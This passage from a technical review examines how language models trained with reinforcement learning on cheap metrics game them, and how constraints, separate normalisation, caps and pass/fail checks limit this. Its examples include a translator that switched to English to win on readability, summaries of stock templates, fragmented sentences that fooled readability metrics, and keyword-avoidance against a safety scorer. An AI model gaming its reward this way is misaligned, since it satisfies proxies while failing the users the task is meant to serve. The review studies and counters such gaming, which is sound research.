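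Under the "at least" form, the intent score kept rising after it had passed its threshold. Training on METEOR may have carried it along, and the way the group limited the multipliers may also have contributed. They converted each multiplier to a weight w between 0 and 1 and gave the remaining weight to closeness:

A = (2 − w₁ − w₂) A_KL + w₁ A_METEOR + w₂ A_intent,

where each A is an advantage. The function they used never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a metric above its threshold still gets a small upward push. For the "exactly equal" form, the weights could range from −1 to 1, so training could also push a metric down.

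In the "at most" form, the reward pushes each metric up while the constraint pushes it back down near the threshold. In an example run, the multipliers and scores swung widely. The group notes that averaging over several runs can hide such swings, and that they are worse when the threshold lies in the middle of a metric's range.

### Thresholds that are slightly wrong

They then repeated the "exactly equal" training with both thresholds 10 per cent lower (about 0.21 for METEOR and 0.43 for intent) and with both 10 per cent higher (about 0.25 and 0.53). Both changes reduced final quality. With the lower thresholds, quality improved faster at first, because the policy soon reached them and training could then focus on keeping it close to the reference model, but quality levelled off too early. With the higher thresholds, training did not keep the policy close to the reference model and pushed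 the metrics past the point where they were useful.

The formula for A explains the second failure. While both metrics fall short, w₁ and w₂ rise towards 1, and the weight on closeness, 2 − w₁ − w₂, falls towards zero. If the policy can't reach the thresholds, training ends up simply maximising the metrics. An intent threshold of 0.53 may well have been unreachable, since the intent-only runs ended around 0.5. In the three-review example, a cap above the score of any good text fails in much the same way.

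A developer who guesses a threshold might be wrong by much more than 10 per cent, so the experiment gives a reason to measure the proxy points. It covered only one task, though, and other metrics may be more or less sensitive.

### Searching for thresholds during the run

Ten preliminary runs and a final one take about 1.4 million training steps in total. To reduce this, Moskovitz and colleagues tried to find the thresholds within a single run using the Nelder–Mead method, a search that needs only a function's values, not its slope.

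For two metrics, the search keeps three pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle. It trains the policy towards each pair and measures the resulting quality score. It then replaces the worst pair with its reflection on the opposite side of the triangle. If the new pair scores very well, the search tries a point further in the same direction, and if it scores badly, the search tries a point closer in.

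To make the search work, the group started the triangle near the untrained model's scores, because random starting points led to impossible combinations, such as a very high METEOR score with a very low intent score. They also limited each pair to an eighth of the run, and reused measurements if a new pair was within 5 per cent of one they had already tried.

A run of 256,000 steps achieved strong results with less than a fifth of the total training. In one example, the search settled on a local peak in quality instead of the highest one. Moskovitz and colleagues also warn that the range of attainable thresholds was small, so the starting triangle may already have contained a reasonable pair of thresholds. They say the method needs testing on harder problems with more than two metrics.

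All of these methods need the quality score during development. The group used it both to find the thresholds and to compare the final policies, so it was no longer a fully independent measure. The comparison between methods is still reasonable, since the group also used the score to set the weights for ordinary PPO. But a developer with a real product would need human ratings or a trusted model during development, so training on cheap metrics would save only part of the cost of evaluation. Without either, the developer couldn't find the proxy points.

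### Averages and unfamiliar texts

A metric can have the right average even if it is unreliable for many individual texts. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) raise a similar objection to constrained PPO, their name for Moskovitz and colleagues' method. They studied a learned reward model and used a stronger model to judge true quality.

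The reward model agreed with the judge about which of two replies was better 75.9 per cent of the time when every token in the policy's replies could plausibly occur at that point in the reward model's training data. For other replies, agreement fell to 58.1 per cent, not much better than chance. The share of these other replies grew as training went on.

A constraint on the average treats both groups alike. According to Dai and colleagues, such methods are also too cautious, because they keep the policy near the starting model even where the reward model is still accurate. Their method gives unfamiliar tokens the lowest possible value and leaves the others unchanged. They report that it prevented overoptimisation better than the baselines in their experiments. This doesn't show whether constraints on a learned reward model work better than an ordinary KL penalty, so it neither confirms nor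 refutes Moskovitz and colleagues' result.

The objection also applies to some cheap metrics. A sentiment classifier's scores may be meaningless for texts unlike its training data. A length count is equally accurate for every text, but length is a poor measure of quality.

### Constraints on the share of outputs

Some requirements apply only to a collection of texts. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, give the example of a model that should always write about sport and mention female characters in half of its texts. No score for a single text can express the second requirement.

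Their method looks for the distribution closest to the reference model, in their case GPT-2, that has exactly the required shares. The solution is

p(y) proportional to π_ref(y) exp( Σ λᵢ φᵢ(y) ),

where φᵢ(y) is 1 if the text has property i and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 per cent of the reference model's texts mention a woman and the target is 50 per cent. Each of these texts then has to become 9 times as likely relative to the others, so λ = log 9 ≈ 2.2. The KL divergence from the reference model is only 0.51. All texts with the property get the same factor, so a text gains nothing by mentioning a woman ten times.

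Unlike Moskovitz and colleagues, Khalifa and colleagues calculate the multipliers before they train the policy. They draw a large sample from the reference model, weight each text by exp( Σ λᵢ φᵢ(y) ), and adjust the multipliers until the weighted shares match the targets. The multipliers don't follow a changing policy, so they can't oscillate with it. However, the match is approximate, because the procedure stops when the total squared error is below 0.01, and a single share could still be off by nearly 10 percentage points.

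The next step is to train a policy to imitate the distribution p. The trainer samples texts and makes each one more likely in proportion to its probability under p divided by its probability under the model that produced it. GPT-2 produces the first samples. Whenever the policy has come closer to p, the trainer uses the policy to produce the next samples, which made training faster in the paper's tests.

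This training discourages a loss of diversity more strongly than a KL penalty does. Suppose p gives two texts a probability of 50 per cent each, and the policy writes the first text 99 per cent of the time. A KL penalty uses KL(π ‖ p), which is 0.64 here and cannot exceed log 2 = 0.69, even if the policy never writes the second text. At β = 0.02, the penalty would be at most 0.014 points. Khalifa and colleagues minimise KL(p ‖ π), which is 1.61 here and grows without limit as the policy's probability of writing the second text approaches zero.

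They measured how often texts met the requirements, how far the policy had moved from GPT-2, and how diverse the texts were. They used Distinct-1 to Distinct-3 to measure diversity within each text and Self-BLEU to measure it across texts, so they could detect a policy that writes the same fluent text every time. They report that the method balanced meeting the requirements with staying close to GPT-2 better than strong baselines did, and that its texts were more fluent and diverse. The experiments on shares also suggested that the method could reduce social bias in a model's outputs.

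The method has two weaknesses when a lightweight classifier detects the property. Texts that the classifier wrongly labels as having the property become more common along with those that do have it. If every text must have the property, samples without it get a weight of zero, so the policy has little to learn from when the reference model hardly ever produces samples with it.

Dymetman's 2026 paper on binary rewards later discussed the risk that a policy collapses onto a single valid output. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest studying whether constraints can prevent such collapse, since a constrained problem may be solvable only by a policy that varies its outputs at random. For example, a policy that always writes the same text can't mention a woman in half of its texts.

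### Why multipliers oscillate, and how to damp them

Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no guarantee for the final policy. Li and colleagues show how the circling arises in a simplified problem where the policy and the multiplier are single numbers and there is no KL term. Each update moves both numbers around the solution and slightly further away from it. If the step size times the strength of the link between the two numbers is 0.1, their distance from the solution grows by half a per cent per update and is 12 times as large after 500 updates.

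A KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model, but it may not be enough to make training converge. In another example from the same paper, a policy chooses between two answers, and the constraint allows it to choose the more helpful one at most 30 per cent of the time. The reference model already chooses that answer exactly 30 per cent of the time, so it is the best policy. With β = 0.05 and fairly large steps, the standard updates still failed to converge to it.

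Li and colleagues propose updates that anticipate the next change. In their experiments with language models, they replaced the latest shortfall by

2 × (latest shortfall) − (previous shortfall).

In the four invented rounds above, the shortfall was 0.30 in round 1 and 0.10 in round 2. The standard rule raises the multiplier from 8 to 9 in round 2. The new rule uses 2 × 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.10 and lowers it to 7, although the average is still below the threshold, because the average is rising fast and would otherwise overshoot. (They apply the rule to the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps it positive.)

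They prove that with such updates the final policy itself converges to the solution if rewards are bounded, the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability, and some policy meets every constraint by a margin. For a neural network, the proof only guarantees that the policy ends up near the solution, at a distance that depends on how accurate the updates are.

The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model, with a learned helpfulness score as the reward and a learned safety score as the constraint. The new updates met the safety constraint and kept helpfulness competitive, while the standard updates ended with worse safety. However, the step sizes were deliberately large and made the standard method unstable, so a careful developer might see a smaller difference. The same two models scored the answers in both training and evaluation, so the test measures stability but can't detect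 gaming of the scores.

The new rule may also be more sensitive to noise. If the errors in two successive averages are independent and equally large, the combination's error is about 2.2 times that of a single average. With small batches, a developer may need a smaller step size, which would make the multiplier adjust more slowly.

### A fixed penalty for violations

Another reply to the instability is to stop adjusting the multiplier. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, use a fixed weight that applies only while the policy violates the constraint. For a minimum average of τ on a cheap metric, their objective would be

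E[q] − λ max( τ − E[r], 0 ),

where q is the main reward. In the invented example, the metric would get its full weight in rounds 1 and 2 and no weight in rounds 3 and 4. The penalty has no memory, so it stops as soon as the average reaches the threshold.

They prove that the policy that maximises this objective misses the threshold by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible size of the main reward. This is because a policy that meets the threshold incurs no penalty, so missing it increases the objective only if the additional reward exceeds the penalty, and the additional reward is limited.

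The proof works if rewards lie between 0 and R_max. The theorem also allows negative rewards, for which the same reasoning only limits the violation to 2ε. For example, suppose that λ = 10 and that one answer just meets the limit and has a reward of −1, while another misses it by 0.15 and has a reward of +1. The penalty of 1.5 reduces the second answer's score to −0.5, which is still better than −1, even though its violation exceeds the theorem's bound of 0.1.

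A strict guarantee also needs a large weight. If the main reward ranges from 0 to 1 and the average may miss its threshold by at most 0.01, the weight λ has to be 100. The metric then counts 100 times as much as the main reward when the average is just below the threshold, but stops counting as soon as the average rises above it. This abrupt change could make the policy move back and forth across the threshold, especially if small batches make the average noisy. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate weight and report that a reasonable choice is enough to keep safety high, but the theorem then guarantees less.

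Their penalty still applies to the average. They chose this because enforcing the limit on every possible output would make training depend on the worst one. A few gamed outputs with extreme scores can therefore still satisfy the constraint, as they can with an adjustable multiplier.

The quality of the metric matters at least as much as the method of enforcing it. Pandit and colleagues examined the harmfulness score in Safe-RLHF, an earlier method that uses adjustable multipliers, and found that it reacted to keywords. One answer told a novelist that picking a lock without a lockpick was unrealistic and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. It scored 0.80 in Safe-RLHF, which counted as unsafe, but 0.05 on their own classifier. A policy trained against the Safe-RLHF score could satisfy the constraint by avoiding certain words without making its answers less harmful. Human evaluators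 preferred the new method's answers in about 60 per cent of comparisons, but the method used both the fixed penalty and the new classifier, so this result alone doesn't isolate the penalty's contribution.

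## Experiments with several cheap signals at once

A developer who can't fully trust one metric can add others to cover its weaknesses. But an added metric only helps if it affects training, and when developers simply sum the scores, one often outweighs the rest.

### A translator that stopped translating

Ichihara and colleagues trained three chat models, each with about 3 billion parameters, to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was the sum of BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a human one, and jReadability, which rates how easy a Japanese text is to read.

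Under GRPO, one of the models, Llama, learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese characters at all. Given a sentence about how technology has changed our lives, it answered in English: "Over the past ten years, our lives have changed a lot because of technology". This scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT, a total of 1.56. A Japanese translation from a policy trained with the paper's method scored 0.40 and 0.69, a total of 1.09. The English sentence got the higher total because its 0.59-point lead in readability outweighed its 0.12-point deficit on BLEURT.

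### Why the more variable score dominates

The imbalance depends on how much each score varies within a group of outputs. GRPO adds the two scores, R₁ and R₂, subtracts the group's mean total and divides by the standard deviation of the totals, σ_T. Neither of the last two steps affects correlations. In a large group, R₁ therefore correlates with the advantage A exactly as it does with the total:

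Corr(R₁, A) = Cov(R₁, R₁ + R₂) / (σ₁ σ_T) = ( σ₁² + Cov(R₁, R₂) ) / (σ₁ σ_T).

If the two scores are uncorrelated, their covariance is zero, so σ_T is √(σ₁² + σ₂²) and the first score's correlation with the training signal is σ₁/σ_T. With standard deviations of 1 and 5, σ_T is 5.10, which gives a correlation of 0.20 for the first score and 0.98 for the second.

A score can vary a lot without being important or even informative. Ichihara and colleagues also tested GRPO on a toy problem with 50 possible actions and three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, because the noisiest one dominated.

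The proposed remedy, MO-GRPO, normalises each score separately within the group and then adds the results to get the training signal. Each normalised score has a standard deviation of 1, so the sum of two uncorrelated scores has a standard deviation of √2, and each score has a correlation of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with that sum. With K uncorrelated metrics, each correlation is 1/√K. The normalisation also puts the metrics on a common scale, so the developer doesn't have to.

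Here is an invented group of four translations in which the more readable ones are less accurate:

| Translation | BLEURT | Readability | Advantage from the plain sum | Advantage after separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | −1.01 | +0.04 |
| B | 0.68 | 0.65 | −0.70 | −0.12 |
| C | 0.66 | 0.75 | +0.13 | +0.09 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.95 | +1.58 | −0.02 |

The plain sum strongly favours D, the least accurate translation, because readability varies much more than BLEURT does. Normalising each metric separately removes this bias, but here the two metrics then conflict with equal weight and nearly cancel, which leaves almost nothing to learn from.

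### What separate normalisation achieved

The results below are for two of the models on a standard translation test. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The win rate is how often GPT-4o-mini preferred a policy's translations to the starting model's, based on both accuracy and readability.

| Model | Training | Win rate | Readability | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
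| Llama | None | 50.0% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Llama | GRPO | 35.6% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Llama | Dr. GRPO | 42.6% | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Llama | MO-GRPO | 68.8% | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Sarashina | None | 50.0% | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Sarashina | GRPO | 66.0% | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Sarashina | Dr. GRPO | 68.4% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Sarashina | MO-GRPO | 76.8% | 0.76 | 0.69 |

Plain GRPO made Llama's translations worse than before training. Sarashina trained the same way beat its starting model in two thirds of comparisons, although its BLEURT score fell by about as much as Llama's. An unbalanced reward can therefore improve the text, perhaps because the judge gave simpler wording more weight than some loss of accuracy. MO-GRPO had the highest win rate for both models.

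For the third model, Qwen, MO-GRPO left the BLEURT score at 0.67 and raised readability only from 0.66 to 0.67, yet the judge preferred the new translations 88.8 per cent of the time. The two metrics barely captured what the judge liked about them.

Ichihara and colleagues also trained Llama to translate into Chinese, using a different readability metric. The starting model failed to write Chinese 14.7 per cent of the time, compared with 68.7 per cent after GRPO and 5.6 per cent after MO-GRPO. They then added a large penalty for any output that a language detector did not recognise as Chinese. With the penalty, plain GRPO failed to write Chinese only 1.2 per cent of the time, and its win rate rose from 33.2 to 71.5 per cent. MO-GRPO with the penalty reached 74.0 per cent, so its lead over GRPO shrank from 38.5 points to 2.5. Once a developer knows about a shortcut, a simple check may be enough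 to fix most of the problem.

Normalising within each group may not be essential. When the experimenters estimated each metric's mean and variance on older translation data and kept them fixed, they saw no gaming, and the results were only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. This needs an extra pass through the data, and the fixed values may not suit other kinds of text.

A third experiment trained the models to follow general instructions using two conflicting rewards, a learned preference score that tends to favour long answers and a score for matching the length of a reference answer. MO-GRPO barely changed Llama's scores, with preference rising from 5.26 to 5.28 and length staying at 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues regard staying close to the starting model as the best behaviour when rewards conflict. The lack of change could equally be due to cancellation, as in the invented example above.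 Rita and colleagues set separate targets for preference and length on a summarisation task, and their policy moved to both.

The experiments had no human raters. The judge's verdict combined accuracy and readability, so it doesn't isolate fluency, and neither the judge nor the two rewards measured diversity.

### Balanced metrics can fail together

A policy can still game all the metrics at once when their influence is balanced. Under MO-GRPO, an output that scores highest in its group on every metric also gets the highest advantage, whether or not it is any good. The stock sentence "A wonderful film that everyone should see" would still beat a sincere review on sentiment and fluency. Normalising each metric separately only changes the weights in the sum, and a text that scores higher on every metric comes out ahead under any positive weights.

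BLEURT may be open to this kind of gaming. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) analysed translation metrics by training translation models to maximise them. The "universal translations" in its title are outputs that BLEURT scores highly whatever the source text. If such an output were also easy to read, it would score well on both rewards in the Japanese experiment, and balancing them would not help.

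Normalising each metric separately also magnifies tiny differences, as GRPO does with a single score. A metric therefore keeps its full influence even when the outputs' scores on it differ too little to matter. Capping each metric before normalisation would solve this, because a metric would drop out of the sum whenever every output in the group reached its cap.

### Easy rewards and hard rewards

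*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) also normalises each reward separately, but out of concern that a sum hides which rewards an output has earned. Suppose there are two pass/fail rewards and two outputs per prompt, and the first output passes neither test. If the second output passes one test, GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If it passes both, the advantages are the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the summed rewards, which has also doubled. Normalising each reward before summing gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. GDPO then rescales all the advantages in a batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

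The method does not preserve every distinction between outputs. Liu and colleagues give the example of three outputs, of which two pass only the first test and one passes only the second. All three have a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues claim that their method would give nonzero advantages, but the normalised rewards are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for the first test and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) for the second, which add up to zero for every output.

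In one experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools, with one reward for making the right calls and another for using the required format. Averaged over five runs, GRPO reached 30.2 per cent accuracy and used the correct format in 76.3 per cent of answers, while GDPO reached 32.8 and 80.7 per cent. When GRPO processed the summed rewards without dividing by the standard deviation, accuracy was 29.3 per cent but the model never produced the correct format.

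On mathematics problems, the rewards were one point for a correct answer and one point for staying within 4,000 tokens. Writing a short answer is much easier than writing a correct one. With both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped. Correctness later recovered, more fully with GDPO, but with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

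Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO exceeded the length limit less often than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one, so the paper's statement that it "consistently outperforms" GRPO overstates the accuracy results. On AIME, the hardest of the contests, neither method matched the accuracy of the untrained models, which had no length limit.

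Liu and colleagues then reduced the weight on length to try to make a 7-billion-parameter model prioritise correctness. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They conclude that weights don't reliably set priorities when one reward is much easier to obtain than another.

A conditional reward worked better. In this version, an answer earned the length point only if it was also correct:

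R = correct + (correct × short), where each term is 0 or 1.

A short wrong answer now earns nothing, so the policy can't collect the easy reward by giving up on the hard one. On AIME, the results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
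| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The conditional reward raised accuracy with both methods but led to more answers over the length limit. It also made the weights work as intended, since lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

Adding a third reward had mixed results. For programming problems, Liu and colleagues rewarded programs for the share of tests they passed, for meeting a conditional length limit and for running without crashes or compilation errors. With GDPO, the third reward reduced errors on all four test sets but also lowered the pass rate on all four. On the Taco set, the share of programs with errors fell from 36.2 to 28.0 per cent, while the pass rate fell from 48.4 to 45.1 per cent. Unlike the length reward, the reward for running without errors was unconditional,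 so a program that does nothing could earn it. This may explain the lower pass rates, although the third reward was associated with higher pass rates under plain GRPO on three of the four sets.

These tasks have checkable answers. The benchmarks scored correctness, format, length and errors, so they don't show what happened to fluency or diversity.

### When separate normalisation made things worse

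A later experiment on designing molecules suggests that the aggregation rule matters more than the normalisation. In *C-MORAL*, Gao, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained language models that write molecules as strings of characters. Given a molecule, the model had to improve some medically relevant properties, such as toxicity, without disturbing those already good. Up to five properties counted at once, and software predicted each from the molecule's structure.

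The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on tasks similar to those in its training. Before reinforcement learning, it succeeded 33.7 per cent of the time.

| Aggregation | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 24.2% | 9.5% |
| Rule that favours balance | 39.7% | 37.3% |
| The same rule, with each property on an S-shaped scale | 48.9% | 47.0% |

With a plain average, both methods did worse than no further training, and separate normalisation did much worse. The molecules it produced also differed most from the ones they were supposed to improve. A likely cause is that the policy improved the easy properties at the expense of the others, which an average allows whether or not each property has equal influence.

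The balanced rule for GRPO was the geometric mean, which is a root of the product of all the scores. For GDPO, the rule was a soft minimum of the normalised advantages,

A = −log Σ exp(−A_p),

where A_p is the advantage for property p. A molecule with advantages of +1 and −1 gets −1.13 under this rule, while one with 0 and 0 gets −0.69. A plain sum would rate them equally, but the soft minimum prefers the balanced molecule. With the balanced rules, both methods beat the starting model, and the gap between them almost closed.

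The S-shaped scale softly caps each property. A property that needs improving scores 0.5 when it reaches its target and about 0.99 when it exceeds the target by the required margin, so further improvement adds almost nothing to the score. A property that is already good scores high only within a band around its original value, much like a target reward. This fits the theoretical case for capping each metric separately. However, the scale also makes the properties comparable, and the experiment did not separate this effect from the effect of capping.

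With a different 7-billion-parameter model and the full method, GDPO did better than GRPO on familiar tasks (43.4 against 40.3 per cent) and slightly worse on unfamiliar ones (35.6 against 37.2 per cent), so neither was clearly better once the aggregation rule was sound.

These results are for molecules and may not carry over to text. The same software predicted the molecules' properties in training and in the final test, so we can't tell from the success rates whether the policies exploited its errors. None of the four evaluation metrics measured how varied the molecules were.

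### Summaries with penalties for known shortcuts

Another way to combine signals is to train on a few scores and add pass/fail checks that each block one known shortcut. *The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2021) used this approach to train GPT-2 to summarise news articles without example summaries.

The main score measured coverage. A program blanked out 15 keywords in the article, and a second network tried to fill in the blanks with the help of the summary. The more it could fill in beyond what it guessed without a summary, the higher the score. Coverage alone gives the policy no reason to write proper sentences, because the blanked-out keywords don't include words like "the" or "she". The experimenters therefore added a fluency score based on how probable another copy of GPT-2 found the text. The total was

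5 × coverage + fluency − 2 if a check failed.

Human summaries scored 0.39 for coverage and 0.61 for fluency, a total of 2.57, so a penalty of 2 would remove most of the reward for a good summary. There were three checks:

- The first failed a summary that repeated any three-word sequence, because generated text often falls into repetition.
- The second failed a summary that reached the length limit without the marker for the end of a text. Such summaries often broke off in mid-sentence.
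- The third looked for fill-in-the-blank patterns. During training, the policy sometimes wrote nothing but sentences of the form "X talks with Y about the Z", filling the slots with names from the article and often getting the facts wrong. The check compared the last 100 summaries and failed a new one if any word had appeared in the same position in more than half of them.

The third check can catch a stock sentence repeated across outputs, which a rule that scores each text on its own cannot. It was the only part of the reward that acted directly on diversity between outputs. In the finished models, 2 per cent of summaries failed the first check, 5 per cent the second and 2.5 per cent the third.

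The paper's first author labelled 200 summaries from each of three systems, the paper's own and two that had learned from human summaries, without knowing which system had written each one. The paper does not report ratings by outside readers.

| System | Fluency score | Ungrammatical | Inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-Generator | 0.508 | 7% | 11% |
| Bottom-Up | 0.538 | 15% | 31% |
| Summary Loop | 0.627 | 18% | 24% |

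The Summary Loop had the highest fluency score, above even the human summaries, but it also produced the most ungrammatical summaries. The three systems' order on the fluency score is the exact reverse of their order on grammar. Three systems and one labeller are not much evidence, and the Summary Loop attempted more rewording, which creates more opportunities for mistakes. Still, the policy was trained on this fluency score, so the score is a poor measure of the policy's fluency. Laban and colleagues point out that the score favours likely sequences of words, which aren't necessarily grammatical.

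The Summary Loop paper did not test diversity with a standard measure. Its system copied passages averaging 7.8 words from the articles, compared with 14.8 and 25.2 for the other systems and 4.2 for people. Passage length shows how much a summary rewords its source, but not how much the summaries differ from one another.

### Simplified news with a product of scores

In *Keep it Simple* (2021), Laban, Schnabel and colleagues trained their next system to rewrite news paragraphs in simpler English, again without examples to imitate. They changed the reward to a product of the scores, so failing any one check reduced it to zero.

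Several of the factors also had a built-in cap or target:

- **Sentence structure.** A readability formula, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, estimates how many years of schooling a text requires. The policy earned the full score for lowering the grade by a set amount, which depended on the original. For a paragraph at grade 10, the target was a drop of 3.1 grades.
- **Vocabulary.** New words had to be more common than the words they replaced, but only by a certain amount. The score was highest at the typical difference in human simplifications and fell on both sides.
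- **Fluency.** A language model compared the probability of the new text with that of the original. A text at least as probable as the original got the full score of 1, so making it even more predictable earned nothing.
- **Content.** The fill-in-the-blank test from the earlier system returned, with about 40 per cent of the words blanked out.

A fixed fluency score has flaws that a policy can learn to exploit, for example by changing capital letters. The experimenters therefore added a classifier trained to tell the policy's paragraphs from real ones. They retrained it after every 2,000 samples, so a trick that fooled it might not work for long. The Summary Loop had kept all its scorers fixed to avoid the risk that scorers trained alongside the policy could help it cheat. That risk was smaller here because the classifier was trained against the policy.

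There were also two pass/fail checks. One rejected outputs shorter than 60 per cent or longer than 150 per cent of the original's length. The other rejected outputs that named a person, place or organisation not mentioned in the original, to discourage made-up facts.

To find out what the main scores contributed, Laban and colleagues trained versions with one of them missing. Without the content score, the policy left out facts, such as that a rover was on Mars. Without the fluency score, it broke sentences into fragments, which lowered the grade level: "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone". Yet the version without the fluency score looked better on almost every automatic measure:

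| Measure | Full reward | No fluency score |
|---|---|---|
| SARI | 0.709 | 0.718 |
| BLEU | 0.526 | 0.611 |
| Paragraphs with a lower Flesch–Kincaid grade | 100% | 99% |
| Paragraphs with a lower Lexile grade | 72% | 95% |
| Content coverage | 0.636 | 0.901 |

SARI (a measure of simplification based on word overlap), BLEU and Lexile (a commercial readability measure) were not part of the reward. None of them measures whether the text consists of proper sentences, so all three missed the problem, which a person reading one paragraph would have noticed at once. Several held-out metrics can therefore agree with one another and still be wrong.

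The full system did better with readers. Crowd workers read short news stories in one of several versions and answered questions until they got them all right. This took them an average of 174 seconds with the original text, 163 seconds with simplifications by professional editors and 143 seconds with the system's version, 18 per cent less than with the original. The system's advantage over both was statistically significant. However, its texts were also 13 per cent shorter than the originals, while the editors' were longer. After an adjustment for length, readers were 6 per cent faster than expected with the system's texts and 15 per cent faster with the editors'.

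The checks did not catch every error. An article about library camps during the pandemic reported that 54 of 70 camps took place "virtually", meaning online. The system wrote that 54 "were held mostly", apparently replacing "virtually" with a synonym for its other sense. The result is nonsense, but it passes both checks because it is short, simple and free of new names. Laban and colleagues call the accuracy check "rudimentary" and report that their models still produced false statements.

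The study tested whether readers could use the texts but did not ask them to rate fluency, and it did not measure diversity.

### Checkable instructions and general quality

A short program can determine with certainty whether an answer has at most five sentences or mentions a required word three times, so it is almost impossible to pass such a check without meeting the requirement. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) trained models on many such requirements at once, adding between one and six to each prompt and using GRPO to maximise a weighted sum of the pass/fail results.

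The models also improved on types of requirement they had not trained on. Pyatkin and colleagues built a benchmark, IFBench, from 58 such types, and an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama improved from 25.5 to 44.6 on it. On IFEval, an older benchmark whose 25 types of requirement did occur in training, the model improved from 81.1 to 92.2. Training with up to five or six requirements per prompt gave better results than training with up to three, even though IFEval never combines more than three.

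The model's answers to ordinary requests got worse. Its score on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares such answers, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. This is a loss of more than a third, though Pyatkin and colleagues describe the damage to other benchmarks as slight. Scores for mathematics, knowledge and reasoning changed by about two points or less, so the model kept its underlying abilities but changed how it weighed a request against the requirements attached to it. For example, if a user asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word occurs twice, many models write a usable recipe and break the rule, while the trained models tend to follow the rule and write a worse recipe.

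This resembles the result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell more than it resembles gaming of a faulty metric. Every check was accurate, but none measured whether the answer was useful, so raising the reward could make answers less useful. Adding more requirements of the same kind doesn't help, because they don't measure usefulness either. Multiplying the scores together wouldn't help either, since a useless answer that meets every requirement still gets the maximum reward.

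The experimenters did not measure diversity, and the AlpacaEval score covers fluency only as part of overall quality. As a remedy, they propose adding a signal from a learned model of human preferences to the reward, so that the policy has to satisfy the requirements and still write something people want. The policy could then game the preference score, as it did in Fu and colleagues' experiments, so it would be sensible to cap that score as well.

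## Experiments with length limits in reasoning models

Length can always be measured accurately, but it is a poor goal when some problems need far more work than others. Since 2025, researchers who train models to reason have tried controlling length with ceilings, exact targets and shared budgets. They often used the same kinds of mathematics test, which makes the designs easier to compare.

### Why reasoning gets longer

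A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers. A longer chain gives it room to check a calculation or try another approach. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) found that accuracy on mathematics problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of length raised accuracy by about the same amount.

*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the company Moonshot AI whose answers grew much longer during training. The extra length improved its results but made the model expensive to train and use.

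Growth in the length of reasoning can also make accuracy collapse. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) gave two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, one point for each correct answer, regardless of length. The chains of thought grew until they no longer fitted into the context window, the roughly 16,000 tokens that prompt and output share. Accuracy then fell, at some points to almost zero. The window did act as a crude ceiling, because outputs that ran out of space earned nothing, and the share of such outputs eventually levelled off below 100 per cent. But the reward does not fall as outputs approach the limit, so a correct answer that ends one token before it still earns the full point.

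### A penalty just before the limit

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, start the penalty earlier. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. To this they added a length term for an output of n tokens:

- 0 if n is at most 16,384;
- (16,384 − n)/4,096 if n is between 16,384 and 20,480;
- −1 if n is above 20,480.

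A correct answer of 18,432 tokens therefore loses half a point and earns 0.5. A correct answer of 20,480 tokens earns 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer. Length has no effect on the reward below 16,384 tokens, so the term works like a cap.

Yu and colleagues tested the model on AIME 2024, an American contest with 30 problems, which it attempted 32 times. Ordinary GRPO, which penalised every output cut off at the length limit even if the reasoning up to that point was sound, reached 30 per cent. Leaving such outputs out of the updates raised the score to 36, a wider clipping range raised it to 38, and the gradual penalty raised it to 41. Two further changes brought it to 50. The penalty's three points are equivalent to about one problem. Its true contribution is uncertain because Yu and colleagues added the changes one after another and give no spread across training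 runs.

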